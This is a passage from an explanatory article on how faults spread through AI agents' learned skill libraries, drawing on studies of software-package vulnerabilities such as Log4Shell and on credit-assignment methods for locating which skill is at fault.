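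Odyssey also shows that depth does little harm when the parts are reliable. Its agent obtained a diamond within 15 minutes in all 120 trials. Shi and colleagues compared Odyssey's skills with those their own system had learned, using a six-step sequence of Minecraft goals. Odyssey's skills succeeded every time on the first attempt, while the learned skills succeeded 67% of the time on the first attempt and 100% by the third. But people had written and tested Odyssey's skills beforehand, an advantage that a self-taught agent doesn't have.

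For written skills, even finding the connections is difficult. *Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) organizes 200 skills into a graph to help agents find the prerequisites of a task. The graph has 173 connections, and 59 skills have none. This suggests a sparse library, but the connections are inferred. The system added 73 by matching one skill's outputs to another's inputs, and a language model approved the other 100. Some are true dependencies, but others join skills that are only similar or interchangeable.

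The graph also changed when the researchers rebuilt it. Across three rebuilds from the same skill records, the overlap between any two sets of connections averaged 0.61, where 1 would mean identical sets. The average fell to 0.30 when a language model also filled in the skills' missing details again. A list of the skills that depend on a faulty one could therefore change considerably from one rebuild to the next.

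Some systems build layers deliberately. *SKILLPYRAMID* (Xiong, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts with libraries of 65, 913 and 71 written skills for three sets of simulated tasks. One language-model agent looks for related skills, and another creates new skills from what those skills have in common. A shared low-level operation becomes an "atomic" skill one layer below the lowest skill it came from, while a shared strategy becomes an "abstract" skill one layer above the highest. The initial construction runs for at most three rounds, so under these rules it can add up to three layers at the top and three at the bottom.

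Extracting an atomic skill is risky because the system rewrites each source skill to refer to it, so several skills that used to have their own instructions for an operation now depend on one version. In small samples checked by hand, Xiong and colleagues found errors in two of 20 atomic skills and four of 20 abstract ones. They acknowledge that wrongly admitted skills may spread through reuse and that the system has no firm way to roll them back. Still, the errors evidently didn't cancel out the benefits on these tasks, since agents with the layered library earned an average reward of 73.7, compared with 65.8 for agents given the same starting skills in a flat library.

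### Do agents reuse what they learn?

A fault can't spread through a library that nobody reuses, and some researchers have argued that this describes many learned libraries.

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examines two systems that solve mathematics problems. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, small proved results that later proofs can use. TroVE writes Python programs and stores helper functions. The developers of both systems had reported better accuracy and attributed it to the growing library.

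LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas but gave the model only 1,233 of them, about 6%, in the attempts that solved a problem. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and no other did. TroVE finished with 15 learned functions. Across 3,201 questions, it reused two of them in correct answers, three times in total. These two functions tested whether a number was prime and whether it was a perfect square.

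Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then disabled the sharing. On 12 problems, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer when it could not pass lemmas between them. TroVE did better without reuse in three of the four subjects they tested. They concluded that the gains came from other sources, such as retrying failed steps and taking a majority vote over many answers.

LEGO-Prover's developers had already offered a partial defense in their original paper, writing that many skills can't be reused directly but help the model as reference examples. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this with newer models by measuring how much of each lemma reappeared in a solution, allowing for edits. The model did adapt lemmas from its prompt, but these were no more likely to show up in two different solutions than lemmas it had never been shown, so each lemma seemed to help with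 only one problem.

They also found that each LEGO-Prover attempt used about 6 to 14 times as much computing as an attempt by the simpler method they compared it with. When both methods used the same amount of computing, the simpler one did about as well or better.

*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result for the other system, TroVE. TroVE's developers had reported 20% accuracy, against 12% for a model without a library. When the plain model was also given 15 attempts per question, it scored 24%. TroVE scored 25% after Sesterhenn and colleagues fixed a mistake in how it chose its final answer. Its original advantage therefore came mainly from extra attempts, which corrects the 2024 explanation.

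This is strong evidence about those two systems but doesn't settle the question for agents in general. Berlot-Attwell worked on all three papers, and the TroVE experiments used a small model from 2023. The 2024 paper also raises the possibility that the test questions gave the systems little to reuse. Competition problems vary widely, and standard Python libraries already cover much of what they have in common. A Minecraft agent, by contrast, repeatedly needs a crafting table.

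Newer experiments show more reuse. In *SkillAny* (2026), a web-browsing agent invoked stored skills in 31% to 56% of its steps, depending on the site, but this measures how often the agent uses skills, not how often skills call other skills. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly compact library and used it often, while the much older GPT-4o accumulated more skills and used them less. This result and the fan-in figures from Programmatic Skill Networks suggest that stronger models build more connected libraries, although each comparison involves only two models.

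In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the best answer to the objection about computing. They had five language models write control programs for simulated robots, with and without a library carried over from earlier tasks, and gave both versions the same time for each task. Where a model succeeded on 30% to 80% of tasks without a library, the library raised its success rate by 12.0 percentage points on average. The gain was 0.9 points where the model already succeeded on more than 80% of tasks, and 3.0 points where it succeeded on less than 30%.

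Kimi-k3 directly reused a skill in a task that involved putting a banana and a Rubik's cube in a bowl. Without the library, its program gripped the banana badly and failed all ten tests. With the library, its program passed all ten by calling a skill from an earlier banana task, which found the banana's long axis and gripped across it. It is harder to tell how much of the overall gains came from reused code, since the library also holds written notes.

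Weaker models still reused little. On the hardest set of tasks, DeepSeek-v4-flash used library code in only 20% of its programs, and Gemini-3.6-flash called most of its skills only once. A library could also do harm by passing on brittle skills and mistaken beliefs. On the same tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% with no library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with another model's. So whether reuse helps depends a good deal on what the library contains.

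### What a hub risks and what it gains

Reuse makes a skill library more useful, but it also makes faults more dangerous. A bad skill mostly wastes storage if agents rarely reuse their skills. With heavy reuse, much of the risk is concentrated in a few hubs, the skills that many others depend on.

But hubs are also tested more. One run of one caller has a 9% chance of exposing the invented `gatherFuel` fault. If ten callers each run once under independent conditions, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.91^10, or about 61%.

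Without a hub, each composite needs its own version of the routine. Suppose 20 composites each contain a private version with a 5% chance of being faulty. On average, one of the 20 is faulty, each version is tested only through its own composite, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. If the composites share a single version instead, there is a 95% chance that all 20 are fine, and one repair can fix them all if they aren't. Sharing seems better for routines that an agent uses often and in varied conditions.

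The extra testing helps only if it happens before the agent builds too many other skills on the one being tested. The fault in `gatherFuel` takes about 11 runs on average to show. If each run belongs to a new composite skill, about ten working skills will already depend on `gatherFuel` by then.

A skill that gradually becomes a hub has at least some record of working for its earlier callers. When a system extracts a new routine from several existing skills, as in SkillPyramid, the routine gets all those callers at once and has no record of its own. It would make sense to test the routine separately before switching the callers over.

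## What bugs in shared software packages show

The best measurements of how faults spread through dependencies come from software packages, which are bundles of reusable code that developers publish for others to use. JavaScript developers share packages mainly through a registry called npm, and Java developers through Maven Central. Both registries are public and each package lists the packages it needs, so researchers can map the dependencies and date the changes. A package is *upstream* of the projects that use it, and those projects are *downstream* of the package. In the example library, `gatherFuel` is upstream of `smeltIron`.

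Most of this research follows *vulnerabilities*, mistakes that an attacker could exploit, because public databases give each one an identifier and a date.

### How many packages depend on a faulty one

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped the 676,539 packages on npm in April 2018. Anyone who installed an average package was trusting code from 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. Developers had chosen few of these packages themselves, because the average package had only 2.8 direct dependencies and the rest were dependencies of dependencies.

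Each of the five most influential packages had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents, while fewer than 4% of packages had at least ten. Zimmermann and colleagues put the average at about 230. That figure is only a rough guide, because by their definitions it should equal the average number of packages that one package trusts, which is about 80.

The reach of vulnerabilities is similarly concentrated. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) matched 832 Maven vulnerabilities with the downstream projects that used a vulnerable version. The median vulnerability reached nine projects, and the most widespread reached 4,386. Nine vulnerabilities accounted for 38.6% of the matches.

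In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) sampled 1.08 million npm packages from a September 2023 snapshot. They found that 21.6% had at least one known vulnerability in their dependencies, and that 23 of the roughly 1,500 vulnerabilities accounted for half of the cases. But these counts show only that a faulty package is present, and a project can depend on a package without ever running its faulty code.

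### Depending on a package without running its faulty code

Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, measured this difference on about 3 million package versions released to Maven over one year. They first flagged every version with a known vulnerability anywhere in its dependencies and found over a million, or 40%.

Then they built a *call graph*, a map of which functions call which, for each package and its dependencies. They identified the faulty functions from the code developers had changed to fix each vulnerability, and searched for a chain of calls from the downstream package to one of those functions. Only about 14,000 versions had such a chain, which is 1.2% of the flagged versions and less than 1% of all versions.

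The gap varied greatly between vulnerabilities:

| Package with the vulnerability | Versions that depend on it | Versions with a call path to the faulty code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| `jackson-databind` | 233,430 | 1,153 | 0.5% |
| `netty-codec-http` | 142,177 | 90 | 0.06% |
| `dom4j` | 47,820 | 1,438 | 3.0% |

The `dom4j` vulnerability had about a third as many dependents as the one in `netty-codec-http`, but 16 times as many that could reach the faulty code.

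The two counts differ so much because a package can contain hundreds of functions, and a typical project uses only a few of them. Mir and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, in 60% of Java libraries, other projects call at most 2% of the functions. Each extra layer of dependencies further reduces the share of code that a project uses. Suppose package A uses one function from package B, and B uses package C only in a different function. A then depends on C but never runs any of it. This helps explain why only 31% of the flagged versions had a vulnerability in a direct dependency, while direct dependencies accounted for more than half of the versions with a call path.

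Some of the call paths that the search found would never trigger the vulnerability, because the search ignored the conditions under which each call happens. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Analysis of Cross-Project Bugs on Software Ecosystems*, took those conditions into account for 31 bugs in Python libraries for scientific computing. They found 25,490 downstream functions and classes that called the buggy code. For each one, they wrote the path to the call as a set of logical constraints, added the conditions that trigger the bug, and checked whether all of these could hold at once. All of them could hold for 1,132 callers, or 4.4%.

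The second comparison fits a library of code skills better. A skill is usually a single function, so an arrow in the skill graph already stands for a call, and most of the gap that Mir and colleagues found disappears. But a skill can still call a faulty function without triggering its fault, as when `smeltIron` calls `gatherFuel` with coal nearby.

The 4.4% figure probably doesn't carry over to skill libraries. Users of a popular software package have usually found the common bugs already, so those that remain tend to appear only with unusual inputs. A skill that has passed a single check could be wrong in everyday cases, so a much larger share of its callers may be able to trigger the fault.

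Written skills are more like packages, because a skill that refers to another skill's folder may need only one of the instructions or scripts in it. Counting every skill that refers to a faulty folder would therefore overstate the damage, and there is no call graph showing which parts each skill uses to correct the count.

Overcounting makes real threats harder to pick out. npm developers surveyed for *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) complained of "too much noise" in security alerts. An agent that retested every nominal dependent after each repair would have a similar problem.

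### Tracing a bug into another project

Scientific Python also provides good evidence on blame, because its projects depend heavily on one another and discuss their bugs in public. In one case, a signal-processing function in the SciPy library malfunctioned in programs that ran several threads at once. SciPy's developers eventually traced the problem to NumPy, the library SciPy is built on. The function used a NumPy Fourier transform that was not safe to run in several threads.

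*How do Developers Fix Cross-project Correlated Bugs?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2017) covers 271 cases like this, each pairing a bug report in a downstream project with a report in the upstream project where the fault lay. In 129 of them (47.6%), developers took more than a day to connect the two, and sometimes more than 100 days. In a survey, 60.5% of downstream developers said finding the cause was difficult or very difficult.

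Tracing these bugs is probably harder than the collection suggests, because it contains only bugs that someone eventually traced. The 2020 study suggests that many cases go unnoticed or unreported. Of the 1,132 callers that could trigger one of its 31 bugs, developers had reported only 49 as affected, though some of the others may never have met the triggering conditions in practice.

Stack traces, communication with the upstream developers, and familiarity with the faulty component helped developers find the cause, and between 63% and 74% of those surveyed chose each one. A *stack trace* lists the function calls in progress when a program fails. It works best when the program stops inside the faulty function. If that function returns a wrong value instead, the program may fail much later, and the trace will list only the calls in progress at that point.

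Once they knew the cause, downstream developers worked around the bug in 60 cases, waited for the upstream fix in 49, and restricted which upstream versions their project would accept in 8. *An empirical study on downstream workarounds for cross-project bugs*, by Ding, Ma and colleagues, examined the 60 workarounds. In 39 of them, the downstream project had passed in something the upstream function didn't handle, such as an unusual data format or an extreme value. The cobblestone fault is similar. Only six cases involved wrong outputs, perhaps partly because those are harder to trace.

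The most common workaround, used in 15 cases, was to call the faulty function only when it was safe. In ten cases developers switched to a different function, in nine they converted the input first, and in three they corrected the output afterwards. Upstream developers had fixed 51 of the 60 bugs, and 43 of those fixes took a different approach from the workaround.

These workarounds were less likely to hide the fault than the tree-chopping code in `smeltIron`. Each one had a public bug report upstream, so others could find the bug even after one project had worked around it. Some also included instructions for their own removal. When SymPy's developers worked around a limit in NumPy, they left a comment saying that the code should change if NumPy lifted the limit. When a NumPy bug affected Dask, a library for large computations, a developer found another project's workaround, and the Dask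 project copied it.

Still, somebody has to remember to remove a workaround, and doing so isn't always safe. SciPy's developers kept theirs after NumPy had fixed the threading bug, because SciPy still supported older versions of NumPy.

### How slowly a fix travels

After someone finds the cause of a bug and writes a fix, every downstream project still has to adopt it. The best-known example is Log4j, a Java library that programs use to record what they are doing. On December 9, 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines.

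A week later, Google (2021) counted 35,863 packages on Maven Central that depended on the affected code, just over 8% of all packages there. The median vulnerability in Maven affects less than 0.1%. The count soon fell by about half, to just over 17,000 packages (about 4%), after the official description of the vulnerability made clear that only one of two Log4j components was faulty.

Only about 7,000 of the original 35,863 packages depended on Log4j directly. For more than 80%, it was more than one level down, and for most it was five levels down. This depth slows repairs because Java developers usually name an exact version of each package they need. Suppose Log4j is five levels below an application. The package just above Log4j has to release a version that uses the fixed Log4j, then the next package up has to release a version that uses that one, and so on up to and including the application.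 If each of these five releases takes 30 days, the whole sequence takes 150 days.

A developer can sometimes shorten this process by naming the fixed version of Log4j directly in the application, but only if they know the application uses Log4j. npm developers more often accept a range of versions, so the next build can pick up a fix automatically, along with any new bugs. But Zimmermann and colleagues point out that many also use a lock file, which freezes every dependency at an exact version until someone regenerates the file.

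Google attributed the delay to dependency depth but did not measure how much each level added. Within a week, developers had fixed about 13% of the packages in the original count. That was fast, given that only 48% of packages affected by earlier critical vulnerabilities in Maven had ever received a fix.

Four years later, 13% of the year's roughly 300 million Log4j downloads still contained the Log4Shell vulnerability, according to Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025). Sonatype sells security tools, but it also maintains Maven Central, so it has the download records. The share of running programs that were vulnerable may differ, because one automated build system can download the same file many times. Sonatype's explanation, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025*, is that developers set dependencies once and forget them, or don't know about the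 indirect ones.

Direct dependents are slow to update too, so depth is not the only cause of delay. In *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025), they took a median of 151 days to adopt an available fix. Hasan and colleagues found a median of 110.6 days among projects that showed no sign of using Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates automatically. The median was 10.4 days among projects that had set the tool to propose every new version. Those projects may be better maintained in other ways, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. These medians are probably too low, because they cover only the 1,677 observed adoptions out of 44,450 exposed cases.

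The vulnerability apparently wasn't the reason most of these projects adopted the fix. Hasan and colleagues read a sample of 171 update proposals and bug reports linked to the adoptions, and only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. The rest were routine updates that happened to include the fix.

The longest delay usually comes before a fix is available. Robinson and colleagues estimate that the median npm vulnerability exists for 4 years and 11 months before that point. Ordinary bugs should come to light sooner, since a vulnerability may do nothing until someone attacks it. But a masked fault in a skill also causes no trouble in everyday use, so it too could last a long time.

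### Where skill libraries differ

A popular package has many independent users. Suppose a fault causes one failure in every 1,000 runs. If 10,000 people each run the package once a day, about ten of them will see a failure on the first day. An agent that runs an equivalent skill five times a day will take 200 days on average to see its first failure. The package's users also work on different machines with different data, while an agent may keep using the skill in the same place, such as a single coal seam. The composite skills that call the faulty skill could partly take the place of independent users if the agent pooled their failures.

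A developer who uses a shared package can also search its issue tracker, and may find that someone has already reported the same failure and identified the cause. A private skill library may keep no failure history. Voyager lists the tasks it has failed, but the list doesn't show which stored skill caused each failure. The Minecraft system of Shi and colleagues keeps a better history, with a success rate for each skill and a record of repairs.

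An agent also doesn't have all three of the aids that developers named. It can have a stack trace if its runtime records one. But it has no upstream developer to ask, because the same model wrote `gatherFuel` in an earlier task, and its reasoning from that task is gone unless the system saved it. The agent loses its familiarity with the code in the same way. However, it can read the source of every skill in its library, and reading a few short functions takes seconds.

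When a package's developers release a fix, existing users keep the old version until they update. This delays the fix but also protects them if the new version is worse. In a skill library without version pinning, all callers that refer to a skill by name get any change on their next call, whether it improves the skill or makes it worse.

Skills that agents or people have copied are closer to the Log4j case, and in some ways worse. A Java project that uses an old Log4j lists the library's name and version, so a scanner can find it. The copied skills that Claude Code users complained about have no such record. Repairs to written skills shared this way could therefore be as slow as repairs to software packages, but without the records that make those repairs possible.

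In a private library whose skills call one another by name, most of the delay disappears. The agent doesn't have to persuade a maintainer, wait for a release or support users with old versions. It can edit `gatherFuel` as soon as it finds the cobblestone line, and that one edit replaces five releases. It also has much less reason to write a workaround. The Python developers wrote theirs after finding the cause, because they didn't control the faulty code. An agent controls all of its learned skills, so if it adds tree-chopping code to `smeltIron`, it probably never found out that `gatherFuel` was at fault.

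## Why the first failure points at the newest code

When a new composite skill fails for the first time, its own code has never worked, while the older skills have worked many times. That makes the new code the better guess for where the fault is, even when the fault is actually two calls further down. An agent that patches `smeltIron` and leaves `gatherFuel` alone may therefore be reasoning well from the evidence it has.

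### The credit assignment problem

Learning theorists faced this problem decades before anyone built a skill library. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment* (2023) traces it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how a machine that wins a game of chess should divide the credit among the decisions that led to the win. If there were a million decisions, Minsky thought that giving each a millionth of the credit could work only if they were largely independent, and that a machine built that way would be a weak problem solver.

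Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them on a simulated computer, and checked whether they had done something very simple, such as combining two bits. After a success, it made each instruction more likely to appear in the same position again. The program solved some of its tasks, but it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky thought this happened because the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines, and these groups form hierarchies.

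A skill is such a group, so a skill library starts with sensible units, but the agent still has to divide the blame among them. Minsky quoted a rule from Allen Newell, another early AI researcher, that the machine should reinforce the subgoals if it achieves a goal and inhibit them if it doesn't. In the example library, this rule would strengthen a faulty `gatherFuel` every time leftover coal let the agent craft the pickaxe anyway, and weaken a correct `gatherFuel` every time `craftIronPickaxe` had a mistake of its own.

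Researchers now split the problem into *temporal* credit assignment, which divides credit over time, and *structural* credit assignment, which divides it over the internal parts that contributed to an action (Tavakoli, *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*). Both problems are central to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards.

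The missing pickaxe involves both. The agent picks up cobblestone early in the run, and the furnace stays cold some time later, so the agent has to connect the failure to a moment well before it. Finding that moment doesn't show which skill is at fault, because all three were running when the agent picked up the stone and any of them could contain the mistake. `smeltIron` might have requested the wrong item, or `craftIronPickaxe` might have sent the agent somewhere with no fuel.

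### A taxi that runs out of fuel

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a case where blame goes to the wrong level of a hierarchy. A simulated taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. A top-level task chooses whether to fetch the passenger, deliver the passenger or refuel. Each of these uses a lower-level task, Navigate, which moves the taxi one square at a time. The taxi loses 1 point for every move and another 20 if it runs out of fuel, which also ends the trial.

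The big penalty arrives during a move, and MAXQ stores all reward information at the lowest level of the hierarchy, so it assigns the penalty to whichever movement was under way. But the mistake was the top-level decision to carry on without refueling, not the move north. If Navigate has no information about the fuel level, it can't learn to predict the penalty either, because the same move from the same square sometimes loses 1 point and sometimes 21. Dietterich calls this the *hierarchical credit assignment problem*.

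Including the fuel level in every part of the hierarchy would make the penalty predictable, but the program would have to learn separate values for every amount of fuel, even for decisions that fuel shouldn't affect. Dietterich instead had the programmer divide the reward by hand, assigning the penalty for moving to the movements and the penalty for an empty tank to the top-level task. This had been easy in every problem he studied. He left finding an algorithm that could do it without a programmer to future research.

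The taxi's penalty lands at the bottom of the hierarchy although the mistake is at the top, and the cobblestone case is the reverse. In both, the part that is active when the bad result arrives is a poor guide to the part that caused it. Dietterich could redirect the penalty because a programmer who knows what each task is for can tell which one should be responsible for fuel. An agent that writes its own skills has to work out for itself what each skill should be responsible for.

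### One failure with two explanations

Suppose `craftIronPickaxe` fails on its first run. The new code may be wrong because it requests two ingots from `smeltIron` when the pickaxe needs three. Or the new code may be fine, and `gatherFuel` collected stone instead of fuel. In both cases, the verifier reports that there is no pickaxe.

Bayes' rule gives the exact reason why this report can't separate them. Take the odds that the primitive and not the composite is to blame:

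odds after the failure = odds before the failure × P(failure, given a faulty primitive) / P(failure, given a faulty composite)

If either fault would certainly have caused this failure, the fraction equals 1 and the failure doesn't change the odds. The agent still suspects whatever it suspected before the run. That is normally the newest code, which is a reasonable starting point.

Running the pickaxe skill again doesn't show whether the fault is in that skill or in `gatherFuel`, because every run uses both. The agent needs to run one without the other, such as by using a meat-cooking skill that also calls `gatherFuel`, or check partway through, such as by looking at the inventory when `gatherFuel` returns.

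Programmers often start debugging by asking what changed last. This can also mislead them when the new code is correct, because the last change may still be why the failure happened today. If `craftIronPickaxe` is the first skill to take the agent away from its coal seam, then adding it did trigger the failure, but the fault had been in the library for weeks.

### Scoring each skill by its record

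Testers of ordinary software have a standard way to compare suspects. They run many tests, record which parts of the program each test used, and give every part a score that rises when it appears in failing tests and falls when it appears in passing ones. Then they inspect the parts from the highest score down. One of the best-known scores is the Ochiai formula:

suspicion = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failing runs that used the part, p is the number of passing runs that used it, and F is the total number of failing runs. The formula multiplies the share of failing runs that used the part (f/F) by the share of the part's runs that failed (f/(f + p)), then takes the square root. A part used in every failing run and no passing run scores 1.

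In a skill library, each task can serve as a test, with the list of skills taken from the call trace. Suppose the primitive `gatherFuel` has 20 passes and no failures when a new composite calls it and fails. This is the first failure, so F = 1. `gatherFuel` scores 1/√21, or about 0.22. The new composite has one failure and no passes, so it scores 1.

The primitive can catch up only through other composites. Suppose the agent writes k new composites that all call `gatherFuel`, and each fails once. The primitive was present in all k failures and still has its 20 passes, so it scores √(k / (k + 20)). Each composite was present in only one of the k failures, so it scores 1/√k. The primitive overtakes when

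k / (k + 20) > 1 / k, which is the same as k² − k > 20.

| Failing composites (k) | Score of the primitive | Score of each composite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

With five failing composites the scores are equal, and with a sixth the primitive scores higher. A primitive with 100 passes would need 11 failing composites to score higher. The number needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of passes, so a long record of passes delays suspicion but doesn't prevent it.

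These figures also assume that no runs pass in the meantime. The invented fault in `gatherFuel` causes a visible failure on only 9% of runs, so there are about ten passes for every failure. If the primitive keeps passing at that rate in its older callers, it overtakes at the thirteenth failing composite instead of the sixth.

If the agent keeps running one failing composite, the composite's score stays at 1, while the primitive's score after n failures is √(n / (n + 20)). That is 0.41 after four failures and 0.91 after a hundred, and it never reaches 1. The primitive still scores lower than the composite if the composite sometimes passes, because those passes are also recorded for the primitive, on top of the 20 it already had. Repetition therefore cannot put the primitive first as long as all the failures come from one composite that always uses it.

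This method also can't separate skills that always run together. In the library of three skills, `gatherFuel` runs only when `smeltIron` calls it. If `smeltIron` calls it every time, their counts will always be identical. The meat-cooking skill would break the tie by also calling `gatherFuel`, which is one more reason a primitive with several callers is easier to diagnose than one with a single caller.

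The formula's scores also depend on which runs count as passes. Suppose that in four of the 20 passing runs the agent picked up cobblestone, and coal already in its inventory hid the error. With an inventory check when `gatherFuel` returned, the agent could have counted those runs as failures. The primitive would then have five failures and 16 passes at the time of the missing pickaxe, and would score 0.49. The new composite, present in only one of the five failures, would score 0.45. The primitive would therefore rank first at the first visible failure, with no further composites needed.

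### How fast suspicion should grow

The Ochiai score ranks skills, but it is not a probability and does not account for how likely each skill was to be faulty beforehand. Bayes' rule includes that prior probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that new code is faulty with probability 0.3 and a stored primitive with probability only 0.02, because a verifier has already approved the primitive. Assume also that a faulty composite always fails, while a faulty primitive spoils half of the calls to it, at random.

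If the primitive is sound, a new composite fails with probability 0.3. If the primitive is faulty, the composite works only when its own code is right and the call happens to escape the fault, which has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. So it fails with probability 0.65. After one failure, the chance that the primitive is faulty is

(0.02 × 0.65) / (0.02 × 0.65 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 4%.

The chance that the composite is faulty is about 98%. The two chances add up to more than 100% because both skills may be faulty. Each further new composite that calls the primitive and fails multiplies the odds that the primitive is faulty by 0.65/0.3, or about 2.2.

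| New composites that have all failed | Chance the primitive is faulty, starting from 2% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 35% |
| 2 | 9% | 54% |
| 3 | 17% | 72% |
| 4 | 31% | 85% |
| 5 | 49% | 92% |
| 6 | 68% | 96% |

If the primitive has a 2% starting probability of being faulty, it is still slightly more likely to be sound than faulty after five composites fail, whereas at 20%, two failing composites are enough to make it more likely faulty than sound.

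Real evidence would usually be more mixed, because 35% of new composites pass even when the primitive is faulty, and each pass halves the odds that it is faulty. With a faulty primitive, an agent would need to try about 15 new composites on average to reach even odds from a starting probability of 2%, or about five from 20%.

Repeating one composite can even make a faulty primitive look less likely to be at fault. If the same code fails four times in a row, a fault in the composite explains that better than a primitive that fails on only half its calls, so the chance that the primitive is faulty drops from 4.2% to 2.3%. If the primitive's fault depends on location and the agent hasn't moved, the repeats add no information and the chance stays at 4.2%.

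So an agent that starts with the new code is usually right to do so, at least if its stored skills are as reliable as assumed in the first column. Starting there is also less risky, because nothing else depends on the new composite yet, whereas an unnecessary edit to `gatherFuel` could break skills that work.

The agent goes wrong if it then discards the evidence. Suppose it blames the first composite, gives up on it, and starts the next task with no record of what happened. When the second composite fails, the agent again puts the chance that the primitive is faulty at 4%. It still estimates 4% at the fifth failure, when an agent that had kept count would estimate 49%. Each judgment is reasonable given what the agent still knows, but it may never suspect the primitive.

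The other way to go wrong is to overrate the verifier, since the starting probability depends on how many faulty skills the verifier lets through. If new code is faulty 30% of the time, and a fault spoils half of all runs, a verifier that watches one run will accept half of the faulty skills. Assuming it accepts all the sound ones, the share of faulty skills in the library is

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%.

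It takes four or five clean runs under independent conditions to bring the chance that a stored skill is faulty down to around 2%. A library whose skills each passed a single check therefore belongs near the right-hand column of the table, even before allowing for a critic that misreads the result. A one-run verifier accepts the subtler cobblestone fault 91% of the time, which leaves a 28% chance that a stored skill is faulty. A stored skill would then be hardly more trustworthy than a new one, and the agent would have little reason to look at the new one first.

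### What Voyager keeps from a failed task

Voyager is a useful case because Wang and colleagues published both its prompts and its algorithm. When GPT-4 retries a function, its prompt includes the previous draft, the messages from the game, any error from the code interpreter, and the critic's advice.

Wang and colleagues give an example of an interpreter error in a function called `craftAcaciaAxe`, which GPT-4 had written. The error text shows the instruction that raised the error, then the message that no item has the name "acacia axe", and then line 18 of the new function, which had called `craftItem` to make one. Minecraft has no acacia axe, so the fault was in the new code, and GPT-4 changed it to make a wooden axe.

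This format works well when everything the new function relies on is built in and has been tested by people. It would be less helpful with a deeper chain of learned skills. If an error from inside `gatherFuel` reached GPT-4 in the same form, the message would show where the program stopped and quote only one line of the code under revision, the line in the new function that started the chain. It would not show that `smeltIron` was called in between.

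Many faults raise no interpreter error, and then GPT-4 depends on messages from the game. *Voyager Local Implementation Insights* (2026), a developer's notes on adapting Voyager for another Minecraft project, praises the built-in functions for reporting a missing precondition instead of failing silently. But a message that the agent is two planks short identifies only the missing item, not the skill that should have supplied it. The developer planned to replace such messages with fixed codes, such as `missing_item`, which are easier for a program to read but don't identify the responsible skill either.

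GPT-4 may still see the faulty skill, because Voyager searches its library again in every round, using the latest messages from the game. A message about missing fuel could therefore bring the code of `gatherFuel` into the prompt, where GPT-4 could read the cobblestone line. But this depends on how similar the skill's description is to the message, since the search doesn't follow the calls from one skill to the next.

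Even if GPT-4 correctly traced the failure to `gatherFuel`, it could not repair that skill. In the published algorithm, Voyager can fetch stored skills and add new ones, but it has no operation for changing a stored skill. GPT-4 rewrites only the new function in each round, so it can only avoid calling `gatherFuel` or compensate for its fault. At best, the retry loop therefore produces a composite skill that works around the faulty primitive.

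The four rounds do produce useful evidence, because each one tries a new draft of the composite while the stored primitive stays the same. Suppose the primitive starts with a 2% chance of being faulty, and a faulty primitive has a 50% chance of spoiling every call in the place where the agent is working. If each draft independently had a 30% chance of being faulty, four failures in a row would raise the chance that the primitive is faulty to 56%. The real figure would be much lower, because drafts by one model for one task are far from independent. A model that has misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again. Still, four failed drafts are better evidence against the primitive than four runs of the same draft.

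After a task fails, Voyager keeps only the task's name. It clears the draft, the game's messages, the interpreter errors and the critic's advice when the next task begins. The prompt for the model that proposes tasks lists the failed tasks under the label "Failed tasks that are too hard".

That label is a diagnosis, and it is wrong when the fault is in a primitive. The same prompt contains an instruction not to propose tasks that are too hard. If the model responds by avoiding tasks similar to those on the list, the agent will write fewer composites that need fuel, whose failures could have exposed `gatherFuel`. As Wang and colleagues point out, Voyager can return to an abandoned task later. It may succeed if there is coal nearby, but it will have no record of what went wrong before. Newer systems that save failures and pool them across tasks are better able to use this evidence.

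### Correcting decisions instead of stored rules

An agent can recover from mistakes in its stored knowledge even if it can't edit that knowledge. Soar, a general problem-solving program from the 1980s, did this. It keeps its long-term knowledge as if-then rules and learns by *chunking*, which means that after working through a subproblem, it stores a new rule that gives the result directly the next time. A learned rule is something like a learned skill, because it saves work and later reasoning can build on it. If the original reasoning relied on something false, the new rule can repeat the mistake without the reasoning that might have revealed it.

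Chunking adds rules but never changes or deletes them, so a wrong rule is permanent. *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* (Laird, 1988) proposed correcting the system's decisions and leaving the stored knowledge unchanged. This is possible because a rule in Soar only contributes a preference for or against some action, and a separate decision step combines the preferences of all the rules that apply.

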